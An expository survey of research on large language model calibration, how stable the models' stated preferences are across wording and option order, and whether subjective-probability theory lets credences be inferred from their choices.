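*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested this idea on 150 factual, technical and open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered in a single turn, in a conversation that built on their earlier answers, or in independent repetitions. Over the five turns of a conversation, Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, although the prediction was that confidence would rise. Changes for the other two models were below 1 point and could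 be due to chance.

Most of the fall in Claude's confidence came from open-ended questions, where it dropped from about 87% to 78%. The result is weak evidence of a general tendency, because it has a p-value of 0.029 and is one of three such tests. Confidence on the factual and technical questions could hardly have risen, since it was already 98% to 100%.

Chat models have extra confidence in their own answers, as described near the start, but changing how the answer is presented can partly correct this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that presenting a model's answer as the user's input when asking for confidence improved calibration by up to 26%. This needs no retraining and leaves the answer unchanged.

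Asking for each estimate in a fresh context removes the earlier answer, which is why Jhang used separate calls. If two estimates then agree, a researcher can tell that the model was not repeating the earlier answer. But a fresh context does not remove an anchor in the question itself. In Lou and Sun's experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same number in all 30 runs, so averaging more runs would not have removed the anchor's effect.

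Asking for each probability in a separate call can also make the estimates less coherent, as it did in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market test. Someone who needs both independence and coherence can ask separately, then reconcile the answers with a fixed formula, keeping a record of the originals. The size of the adjustments shows how inconsistent the original answers were.

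## How stable the preferences stated by language models

Changes to the prompt, such as a new question format or an extra remark, can shift both a model's probabilities and its stated preference between two outcomes. Some researchers find that large models have coherent preferences, while others find that trivial details change the models' choices. They disagree partly because "unstable" can mean several things.

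### Four kinds of instability

| Kind | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Given the same prompt ten times, a model picks tea six times and coffee four times | Repeat the identical prompt in fresh contexts |
| Order or wording effect | It picks whichever drink comes first | Swap the options, change their labels or rephrase the question |
| Cycle | It picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea | Compare every pair in a set of three |
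| No preference | It picks tea when it has to choose, but "no preference" when it can | Add a neutral option, or make one drink slightly better |

A researcher might ask a model to choose between tea and coffee 20 times, listing tea first ten times and coffee first ten times. A model that answers at random and a model that always picks the first drink could both choose tea ten times. The researcher can distinguish them only by looking at the results for each order separately.

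Random answers also produce cycles. If a model picks at random with equal odds in each of the three pairs in a triple, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles, so 25% of its triples will be cyclic by chance. A cycle is good evidence of conflicting preferences only if the model makes each of the three choices in most runs.

If a model is indifferent between tea and coffee, a small bonus, such as a biscuit with the tea, should make it choose the tea. If it still shows no clear preference whichever drink comes with the biscuit, then either it cannot rank the two drinks, which is a failure of completeness, or it is not responding to the content of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds a placebo test in which the two options are identical, so any tendency to pick A over B must come from the position or the label.

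### How researchers measure preferences

Much of the debate concerns an experiment by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and combined the replies into a probability that the model picks the first outcome over the second. Nothing happens as a result of these choices, so they are stated preferences. The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to test, so a program selected those likely to be most informative.

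The researchers then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. Each outcome has a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x in Φ(1) = 84% of choices. If both variances are 2, this falls to Φ(0.5) = 69%.

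The fitted means always form a ranking, even if the choices they were fitted to contain many cycles, so obtaining a utility function is not evidence of coherence. A better test is whether the function predicts choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues counted how often the function correctly predicted which outcome the model would pick more often. In this test, a 55% preference counts the same as a 100% preference.

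### Signs of coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Models with higher MMLU scores were more decisive, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

Models with higher MMLU scores also came closer to expected utility theory. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 1 for $100 and −1 for $0. A lottery with an equal chance of each should then have a utility of 0. If the model's choices about the lottery imply 0.3, the error is 0.3. The average error fell as MMLU scores rose, including for outcomes with unstated odds, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that outcome should match the average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely the model thinks each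 one is, so the test covers the model's beliefs as well as its preferences.

When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore also predict answers outside the forced choices, but with many exceptions.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the language, punctuation, question wording or option labels had little effect on the average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They measured this with correlations across outcomes, which can stay high even when some preferences reverse. Suppose five outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.1, 5, 5.1 and 10, and a new wording changes them to 0.1, 0, 5.1, 5 and 10. Two of the ten pairwise preferences have reversed, but the correlation is above 0.999. The test is good evidence that large differences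 in utility survive rewording, but not that small ones do.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeated the test for cycles with 20 models. When the options came from the question site Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Without the models that strongly favoured the option in one position, the correlation was −0.60. For options from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias. When position decides most choices, averaging over both orders leaves results near 50%, where small random differences can create cycles.

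### What averaging over both orders hides

Averaging over both orders can also produce a coherent ranking from choices that depend mostly on order. Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time when the better outcome comes first and 80% of the time when the worse one does. It then picks the first option 85% of the time overall, but the better outcome still wins (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55% of the time. If this holds for every pair, the averaged choices form a perfectly consistent ranking.

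The average understates how strong the underlying preference is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates preference from position by taking half the difference between the results for the two orders. On the log-odds scale, the example gives:

preference = ½ [ln(0.9 / 0.1) − ln(0.8 / 0.2)] = 0.41

position effect = ½ [ln(0.9 / 0.1) + ln(0.8 / 0.2)] = 1.79

If the position effect is the same in both orders, the better outcome would win 60% of the time without it, instead of 55%. This difference matters when researchers infer a probability from the strength of a preference.

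Real models can behave much like this example. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of names, using 50 wordings and both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first name 82% of the time. A name that wins in both orders must win once from second place, and second names won only 18% of comparisons, so the same name can have won in both orders at most 36% of the time. The name more popular among babies born in 2020 still won 65% of comparisons, so the model had a detectable preference, but the order of the names decided most individual choices.

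Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are a way for a model to express indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities predict choices much better.

The dollar example is persuasive for that choice, but the better predictions do not prove the general claim. Averaging would also improve predictions if the model had an ordinary position bias. Choices where one option is clearly right can distinguish the two explanations, because a model that uses position only to express indifference should pick that option in both orders.

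### Order effects where one answer is right

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, ran such a test on 30 models. Each model received 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a time horizon, the period within which results count. If the horizon is two years, the model should choose the $20,000 because the larger sum arrives too late.

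The researchers changed the order of the options, the labels, the size of the later reward and the scenario. The table shows how often four of the models made the same choice in both orders:

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
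| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

A model that answered at random would choose the same option in both orders half the time. With a two-year horizon, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 never did so, which means its choices depended entirely on position. It is hard to call this indifference, because the horizon rules out one of the options. The same model was highly stable with no horizon and perfectly stable with a ten-year horizon, so a single stability score would hide this variation.

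The frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of the prompts with horizons of one to five years. But consistency alone does not show that a model weighs time and money carefully. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the smaller Claude models followed a simple either-or rule that broke down at longer horizons. Changing the labels from a/b to x/y affected several model families at one to five years, but rarely affected most models at six months or ten years. Changing the scenario moved some models' preference for the later reward by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

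### Small improvements that reverse a choice

If a model prefers a happy person to a saved alligator, it should also prefer a happier person to the alligator. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through ordinary happiness, to the most intense happiness of someone's life, always for ten minutes. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. The step's win rate should never fall as the outcome improves:

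p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But across 16 combinations of model and settings, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never fell as the steps improved. For example, the slides for *Incoherent Values?* show that GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over saving an alligator less often than it chose mild happiness over saving one.

A single fall is enough to make a curve fail. If each of the six steps up had an independent 8% chance of a fall, about 61% of the curves would pass. A cycle in the model's usual choices requires the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it, so many falls do not create one. If the win rate drops from 95% to 90%, for example, both versions still usually beat the alternative.

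This helps reconcile the result with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles. Their triples came from a varied set of outcomes, many of them far apart in value, while the outcomes in the ladders are close together. Random variation probably doesn't explain most of the falls, because Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0 and found that most win rates were near 0% or 100%. The models seem to rank clearly different outcomes well but to be inconsistent when they compare each of two similar outcomes with a third.

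A weakness of the test is that a model can pass by ignoring the improvements. If it never chooses the happiness over the alligator, its curve stays at 0% and so never falls. That may be a coherent preference, but it is little evidence that the model can weigh different amounts of happiness. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest share in the experiment. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed on only 25%, although 86% of its curves showed a clear trend.

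Ajayi and colleagues also question whether coherence grows with model size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini passed on 54% of curves and the larger GPT-5.4 on 41%. With reasoning, their pass rates rose to 74% and 59%, though GLM-4.5 Hybrid's fell from 80% to 71%. The GPT-5.4 results are evidence against a steady improvement with size within one model family, but Mazeika and colleagues compared models over a much wider range of ability.

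Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 38% for personal freedom and 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the experiment is too small to show which values are generally least coherent. These two subjects had only three and four ladders, and religion, another subject with a low pass rate, had one.

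### When a model can decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues' most striking result was that GPT-4o seemed to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country, where N is the number of lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂) / a. When a is small, a slight preference produces a very large exchange rate, which can sound much more extreme than the choices behind it. In an invented example where a is 0.2 and b differs by 0.46, the exchange rate is about 10 to 1. With variances of 0.5, however, the model would choose one life from the favoured country over one from the other only Φ(0.46) = 68% of the time.

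Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o had to favour one country in each comparison, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale included "no preference", which GPT-4o chose every time.

This is strong evidence against reading the forced ranking as a considered judgment about whose lives matter more, but it does not show that the ranking is meaningless. GPT-4o may have learned that valuing lives equally is the acceptable answer, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny having such preferences when asked directly. The ranking could still influence the model's decisions when it cannot stay neutral, such as when it must choose where to send a single rescue team. Testing this influence would require observing the model's decisions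 in realistic tasks.

### Wording, formats and general principles

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another test, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference for long-term or short-term thinking (effect size 0.77) but almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.02). Asking for reasons first changes more than the format, so a shift in the rating is not necessarily an error. The survey changes are better evidence of instability because they don't change what the question means.

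The method of measurement can matter as much as the wording. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a standard questionnaire about receiving money now or later, and also searched for the amount at which it would agree to wait. The usual formula for the present value of an amount A after a delay of D days is:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The questionnaire gave k = 0.0025, so $100 in 100 days would be worth $80 now. The search gave a median k of 0.018, which would make the same payment worth $36. Human participants in an earlier study had a k of 0.013, so the model looks far more patient than people on the questionnaire and less patient in the search.

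In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles models favour in general with their choices in specific situations. They asked each of 23 general questions in ten wordings, then measured how much the share of answers favouring a principle changed in the specific cases. If a model favours caution in nine of ten general answers but only half of its specific choices, this deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on questions about reciprocity (0.62) and least on fairness (0.20).

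These figures probably overstate inconsistency. One general question asks whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, while its specific version tells the model to play a character and choose between two possible partners. A character's taste can differ from what the model believes about people in general, so different answers need not conflict. Another general question asks whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, but one of its specific cases involves sacrificing two. A person could reasonably accept the first sacrifice and reject the second.

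### Which preferences look stable

Preferences between clearly better and worse versions of the same outcome look stable, at least in capable models, and so do some broad tendencies. All five models in Blumer and colleagues' experiment preferred names that were popular in 2020 and larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of comparisons. These tendencies appeared across the 50 wordings taken together, but their strength varied between wordings. The variation usually had no obvious explanation, though sometimes there was a plausible one. For example, asking which item a model would "select first" may favour the one that comes first alphabetically.

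Individual choices are less dependable, especially in smaller models. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), swapping the options changed 17% to 31% of the choices made by three open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Close trade-offs between different kinds of good, such as happiness and an animal's life, also look unstable, even in some frontier models. Exchange rates between human lives are even less dependable, because they depend on forcing the model to choose and on the curve researchers fit to its answers.

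## Whether a probability has meaning without stable preferences

Unstable preferences matter for probabilities because the classical theory of subjective probability infers people's credences from their choices. If a model's choices change with the order of the options, the inferred credence changes too, even though the event is no more or less likely. A sceptic can go further and argue that when a model with unstable preferences answers "70%", it has no credence to express.

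### Credences inferred from choices

Frank Ramsey described one such method in *Truth and Probability*, an essay he wrote in 1926. It starts from a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but is indifferent between "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" and the reverse. The traveller's credence in heads must then be 0.5. Gambles on the coin can now measure utilities, which can in turn measure other credences. Take the earlier values of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a ticket that gives Cardiff if it rains in Paris tomorrow and Amsterdam if it doesn't, then:

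credence in rain = (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75

Ramsey only sketched the theorem behind this method. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls it somewhat incomplete and offers a new theorem that does not rely on ethically neutral propositions.

De Finetti's method treats the betting price a person considers fair as their credence. It is simpler than Ramsey's method, but it assumes that every extra cent is worth the same to the person.

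In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from preferences alone. He described an act as a list of outcomes, one for each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, leads to "dry but burdened" whether or not it rains. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. The axioms include transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore outcomes that two acts share. If two bets both pay $5 when it snows, the $5 should not affect which bet someone prefers.

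Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter method in *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), using a roulette wheel with known odds to measure beliefs about a horse race. One ticket gives a prize if a certain horse wins, and another gives the same prize with chance q on the wheel. If a person is indifferent between the tickets when q is 0.3, their credence that the horse will win is 0.3.

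These theorems show that a person with orderly preferences chooses *as if* they had certain credences. They do not settle whether those credences are also states of mind. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped his earlier psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

### When a prize is worth more if the event happens

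All these methods work only if a prize is worth the same whether or not the event occurs. A dollar may be worth more to a farmer in a drought, for example, when the harvest fails. The farmer may then prefer a ticket that pays out in a drought both because a drought seems likely and because the money would be worth more, and the farmer's choices don't show how much each reason contributes.

The algebra makes the problem plain. If P(s) is the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of outcome x, an act that gives outcome f(s) in state s has the expected utility:

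Σ P(s) u(f(s))

Now pick any other probabilities Q(s), as long as none of them is 0, and multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by P(s) / Q(s). The sum is exactly the same:

Σ Q(s) × [P(s) / Q(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ P(s) u(f(s))

If a farmer's choices all fit a credence of 0.30 in a drought and a constant value for money, they fit a credence of 0.46 equally well, provided a dollar is worth half as much to the farmer in a drought. Savage's theorem picks out a single set of probabilities only because it assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world occurs. More choices of the same kind cannot test that assumption, because both descriptions predict the same choices.

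### How preferences distort a reported probability

Paying someone for an accurate report doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 0.80 receives $1 minus the squared error of their report c. The Brier rule makes c = 0.80 the best report for anyone who values every dollar equally. But if the forecaster's utility is the square root of the payment, the expected utility is:

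0.8 × √(1 − (1 − c)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − c²)

This is highest at c = 0.74. A truthful report pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.74 pays about 93 and 46 cents. The forecaster gives up 3 cents in the likely case to gain about 10 in the unlikely one. Anyone reading the report as a credence would underestimate how sure the forecaster is.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), a chapter that draws on earlier work by Kadane and Robert Winkler, compares three procedures. In the lottery procedure, the expert compares a bet on the event with a lottery of known odds, as in Anscombe and Aumann's method. A scoring rule pays the expert for accuracy. In the promissory note procedure, the expert prices a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens. The table shows when the best report equals the expert's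 credence. "Outside stakes" means the expert has something else to gain or lose from the event.

| Expert's situation | Lottery | Scoring rule | Promissory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility linear in money | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Nonlinear utility, no outside stakes | Equal | Equal only in the limit, as payments shrink to 0 | Equal only in the limit, as payments shrink to 0 |
| Nonlinear utility and outside stakes | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |

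Small payments help because utility is nearly linear over a small range. If the square-root forecaster already has $100 and cares about total wealth, the best report is just below 0.80. If the payment is the forecaster's only money, the best report stays at 0.74 however small the payment is.

Outside stakes can have more drastic effects, and Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium. Trading in a market can completely hide a belief, as a simple case shows. An expert with $100, logarithmic utility and a credence of 0.8 in an event can buy tickets at 50 cents that pay $1 if it happens. The expert does best by buying 120, which leaves $160 if the event happens and $40 if it doesn't. An extra dollar is then worth only a quarter as much to the expert if the event happens as if it doesn't. Asked for a fair price for one more small ticket, the expert will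 therefore say 50 cents, the market price, despite having a credence of 0.8.

The effect has a general formula. Suppose payoffs count k times as much when the event happens, and let p be the credence. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster's expected penalty is kp(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², and the report that minimises it is:

c = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the best report is 0.18 if k is 0.5, 0.30 if k is 1 and 0.46 if k is 2, even though the belief is the same. Using a lottery instead doesn't remove this distortion, because the lottery's prize is also worth k times as much if the event happens. The bet on the event has value kp and the lottery with chance q has value q(kp + 1 − p), so the person is indifferent when q = kp / (kp + 1 − p), which is the same as the best report.

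Preferences can also make an accurate number look insincere. Imagine a model that screens bank payments, puts the chance that one is fraudulent at 6%, and blocks it. If missing a fraud is r times as bad as blocking an honest payment, blocking is the better choice when:

r × p > 1 − p

At a 6% chance of fraud, blocking is justified only if r is at least 0.94 / 0.06, or about 15.7. A bank that loses far more from a fraud than from an annoyed customer might well accept that ratio. But if the two mistakes are equally bad, the model should block only when the chance of fraud is above 50%, so it is either acting on a probability much higher than 6% or not weighing the costs at all. The single decision fits all of these explanations, but changing the costs, or using tests that need no known utility function, can separate some of them.

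### The argument from unstable preferences

A sceptic can turn these difficulties into an argument:

1. A probability has content only through choice.
2. Reading a probability off choices requires fixed preferences.
3. A language model's preferences are not fixed.

Therefore, a language model's numbers express no definite credence.

The conclusion follows only if the preferences that vary are the ones the inference requires. It also concerns credences rather than accuracy, so a sceptic could accept that a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and still deny that the model believes them.

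### Credences as states of mind

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of what a credence is. Behaviourists regard it as a formal construct derived from choices, as in Savage's theorem, while mentalists regard it as a real mental state that, together with utilities, causes choices. If the mentalists are right, the sceptic's claim that probabilities have content only through choice is false. On this view, unstable preferences would make a credence harder to detect but would not remove it.

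Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite written percentages, sampled frequencies and token probabilities as evidence, rather than the consistent choices a behaviourist would look for. Many of them also want models to be honest about their confidence, and they recognise that a model could achieve good calibration just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

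That interpretation leaves open whether models have any credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that they do, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence because training teaches it to reproduce how people talk. A better argument is that credences might best explain what models can do. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes its layout may have degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability.

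Probes provide some support, since they can predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also succeed by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth, rather than beliefs. And even a belief-like state might only mark claims as true or false, without a degree of confidence. The objection about desires seems weaker, because it is hard to see why a model's desires would correlate with facts such as the capitals of countries. The objection about degrees is more serious, because a probe's output of 0.7 may only mean that the probe is right 70% of the time about whether the model marks a claim as true.

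Even if a model has credences, a researcher needs some way to measure them. Keeling and Street examine the three usual sources of numbers:

- A written percentage comes from a random draw, so a model with a fixed credence may write 90% once and 95% the next time.
- The distribution of many answers depends on settings that the user picks, such as temperature and top-p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and no restriction, but they see no positive reason to expect the resulting frequencies to match a credence.
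- Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm a claim, so their probabilities should count together. Dividing by the total for all affirmative and negative words removes irrelevant tokens, but also "probably" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude.

These objections differ in strength. Randomness in a single answer is ordinary measurement noise, and averaging many answers would deal with it. The problem with words such as "probably" depends on how often the model would use them. If "Yes" has probability 0.70, "No" 0.10 and "probably" 0.12, the rescaled value is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.88. Counting "probably" as 70% of a "Yes" lowers it to 0.78 / 0.92 = 0.85, but nothing in the model makes 70% the right weight. If "Yes" and "No" together have 98% of the probability, as they may when the prompt allows only these replies, the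 choice of weight can move the result by at most about 2 percentage points. The most damaging objection is that two wordings of the same question can produce different token probabilities, because there is no rule for deciding which wording reveals the credence.

### Beliefs without betting

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a test for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that does not require betting behaviour. An internal representation counts as more belief-like the better it meets four standards: it is accurate, it is coherent, it works in the same way across subjects, and the model uses it to produce its output. The last standard keeps part of the sceptic's premise, that a state which never affected a model's behaviour would not be a belief. But it is much weaker than what a representation theorem requires, because an internal signal could influence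 a model's answers in a regular way even if the model had no stable preferences about how much of one good is worth another.

These standards are a matter of degree, and a model could meet them on geography but fail them on politics. The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Probes often separate true claims from false ones, but many models' stated probabilities violate simple rules such as p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

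Another way to avoid preferences is to judge credences by accuracy. On this approach, a credence is an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and a good one is close to it. James Joyce developed an argument of this kind in 1998 to show that credences should obey the rules of probability, without any bets. Take credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and compare them with 0.55 and 0.45:

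| Weather | Total squared error, 0.6 and 0.5 | Total squared error, 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.410 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| No rain | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.610 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever the weather turns out to be, so even an agent that never bets and wants nothing has a reason to be coherent.

Squared error itself reflects a preference, since it treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones. But researchers choose this measure openly and can keep it fixed, so it doesn't depend on what the model prefers. The more important limit is that accuracy explains only what makes a credence good. It can't establish that a number is a credence, since a random number between 0 and 1 also has a squared error.

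Rejecting the sceptic's first premise therefore means that language models could have credences, but it doesn't show that they do. A firm behaviourist won't be persuaded, and for them the argument depends on how much stability a choice requires.

### How much stability is enough

Savage's theorem assumes orderly preferences over an enormous range of acts, which no person has either. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If having credences required fixed preferences over all these acts, most people would have no credences. Some theorists may accept this, but the argument would then apply to people as much as to language models.

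Anscombe and Aumann's method needs far less. Let u be how much better a prize is than no prize. A ticket that gives the prize if it rains is worth p × u, and one that gives it with chance q is worth q × u. The person is indifferent when q = p, whatever the size of u. The prize could therefore be worth twice as much in one conversation as in the next without affecting the inferred credence. But the prize must always be better than nothing, and its value must not depend on whether it rains.

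This refutes the second premise as the sceptic states it. Much of the instability described in the previous section concerned how strongly models prefer one thing to another, or how they trade off different kinds of goods, such as happiness and an animal's life. A procedure with a single prize avoids such trade-offs. Ajayi and colleagues found that models usually rank clear improvements correctly, so it should be possible to find a suitable prize.

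If a model always picks whichever ticket is listed first, its credence in rain can't be inferred from its choices, even by averaging over both orders. If the prize is more valuable to the model when the event happens, the inferred probability is wrong even if the model never contradicts itself. So a credence can be inferred without perfectly stable preferences, but having them doesn't guarantee that the inferred credence is right.

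### Instability in some subjects but not others

The third premise is also too broad. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results show that the same model can choose consistently in some settings and by the position of the options in others. A sceptic who relies on exchange rates between human lives has shown that models lack settled preferences about lives, but not that they lack them about passing a software test or earning a point.

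A credence in rain should be the same whichever stable preference a researcher uses to measure it. If bets for points and decisions about postponing a picnic both imply 0.7, two unrelated preferences support the same number, and the model's inconsistent views on other subjects seem irrelevant. If the two imply 0.7 and 0.4, either the value of one of the outcomes depends on the weather or the model has no single credence in rain. So the argument from unstable preferences works best as a warning about particular cases, such as a close trade-off that flips with wording, where a researcher has no good reason to infer an exact probability from the choice.

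A weaker conclusion holds even then. If every reasonable way of inferring a model's credence in rain gives a value between 0.5 and 0.7, the model's behaviour rules out 0.2 and 0.95, even if it doesn't express a definite credence.

### Forecasts that nobody believes

Even if the sceptic is right that no model has any credences, a model's numbers can still be good forecasts. A computer simulation of the atmosphere gives a 70% chance of rain without believing anything, and people can check whether it rains on 70% of such days. Calculating the Brier score requires only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the forecaster's preferences. Platt scaling even replaces the model's output with a number the model did not produce.

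Keeling and Street describe this as the difference between eliciting useful probabilities and measuring a model's confidence. Useful probabilities are enough for deciding which patches to review, but determining whether a model is lying requires measuring its confidence, because a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe.

The two aims also overlap more when there are no outcomes to check. A record of calibrated forecasts supports the next forecast of the same kind, whatever produced it. No such record exists for a question about 2040, so a user needs some reason to think that the long-range number draws on the same knowledge as the short-range ones. The user would have such a reason if the numbers expressed a belief that the model uses across many subjects, but not if they came from a habit of writing plausible percentages.

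### Whether an answer is a choice

When a user asks "How likely is rain?", the model gains and loses nothing by its answer. Kadane and colleagues' results for scoring rules concern payments that approach 0. If the payment is exactly 0, every report has the same expected utility, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the truthful one. An unpaid person may still report honestly out of habit or principle, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

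A behaviourist could reply that the model's answer is a choice, since the model chooses which words to output, but inferring a credence from that choice requires knowing how much the model values each possible answer. A model that has learned to be cautious about health might put the chance of a serious illness at 0.46 when its other behaviour suggests 0.30. The formula above predicts this difference if missing an illness counts twice as much as a false alarm. This distortion can occur without any payment, and recalibration on other subjects might not correct it.

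Training is a more natural place to look for the incentive. A model trained with the combined reward for correctness and calibration received a score for each stated probability, and the training procedure raised its average score. The square-root problem does not arise there, because the procedure maximises the average of the reward itself. Researchers also know the reward exactly, which they never do with a person's utility function. Training on this reward explains well why the stated probabilities fit the outcomes on the training questions. It doesn't show that the trained model wants points, or that it chooses anything when a user later asks about rain. Most models have also had training that rewards human approval, and nobody has a formula for what the raters valued.

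Researchers can try to make the question more like a choice by describing a bet. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) told models to price each possible answer to a question. A correct answer would pay $1, and the model was to maximise its expected profit. This method was better than the alternatives they tested at detecting ambiguity in questions that could have several right answers depending on how one read them.

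The result is useful, but it is poor evidence that the models were betting. No money changed hands, and the program repeated the request until the prices added up to $1, so the accepted replies don't show that the models were coherent on their own. The instructions also don't quite describe de Finetti's bets. If two answers are both certain to be correct, each ticket will pay $1 and is worth $1, but the required total forces lower prices, such as 50 cents each. A model that follows the instructions is dividing a dollar among the answers, which may be a good way to reveal ambiguity without giving fair prices for the tickets.

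### Probability ranges

De Finetti assumed that people have one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket. Many people would buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 30 cents or less, sell it for 45 cents or more, and do neither in between. Their preferences are incomplete because they don't prefer either the ticket or 40 cents to the other, yet don't consider them equally good. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents such a person with a range from a lower probability of 0.30, the highest price at which they would buy, to an upper probability of 0.45, the lowest price at which they would sell.

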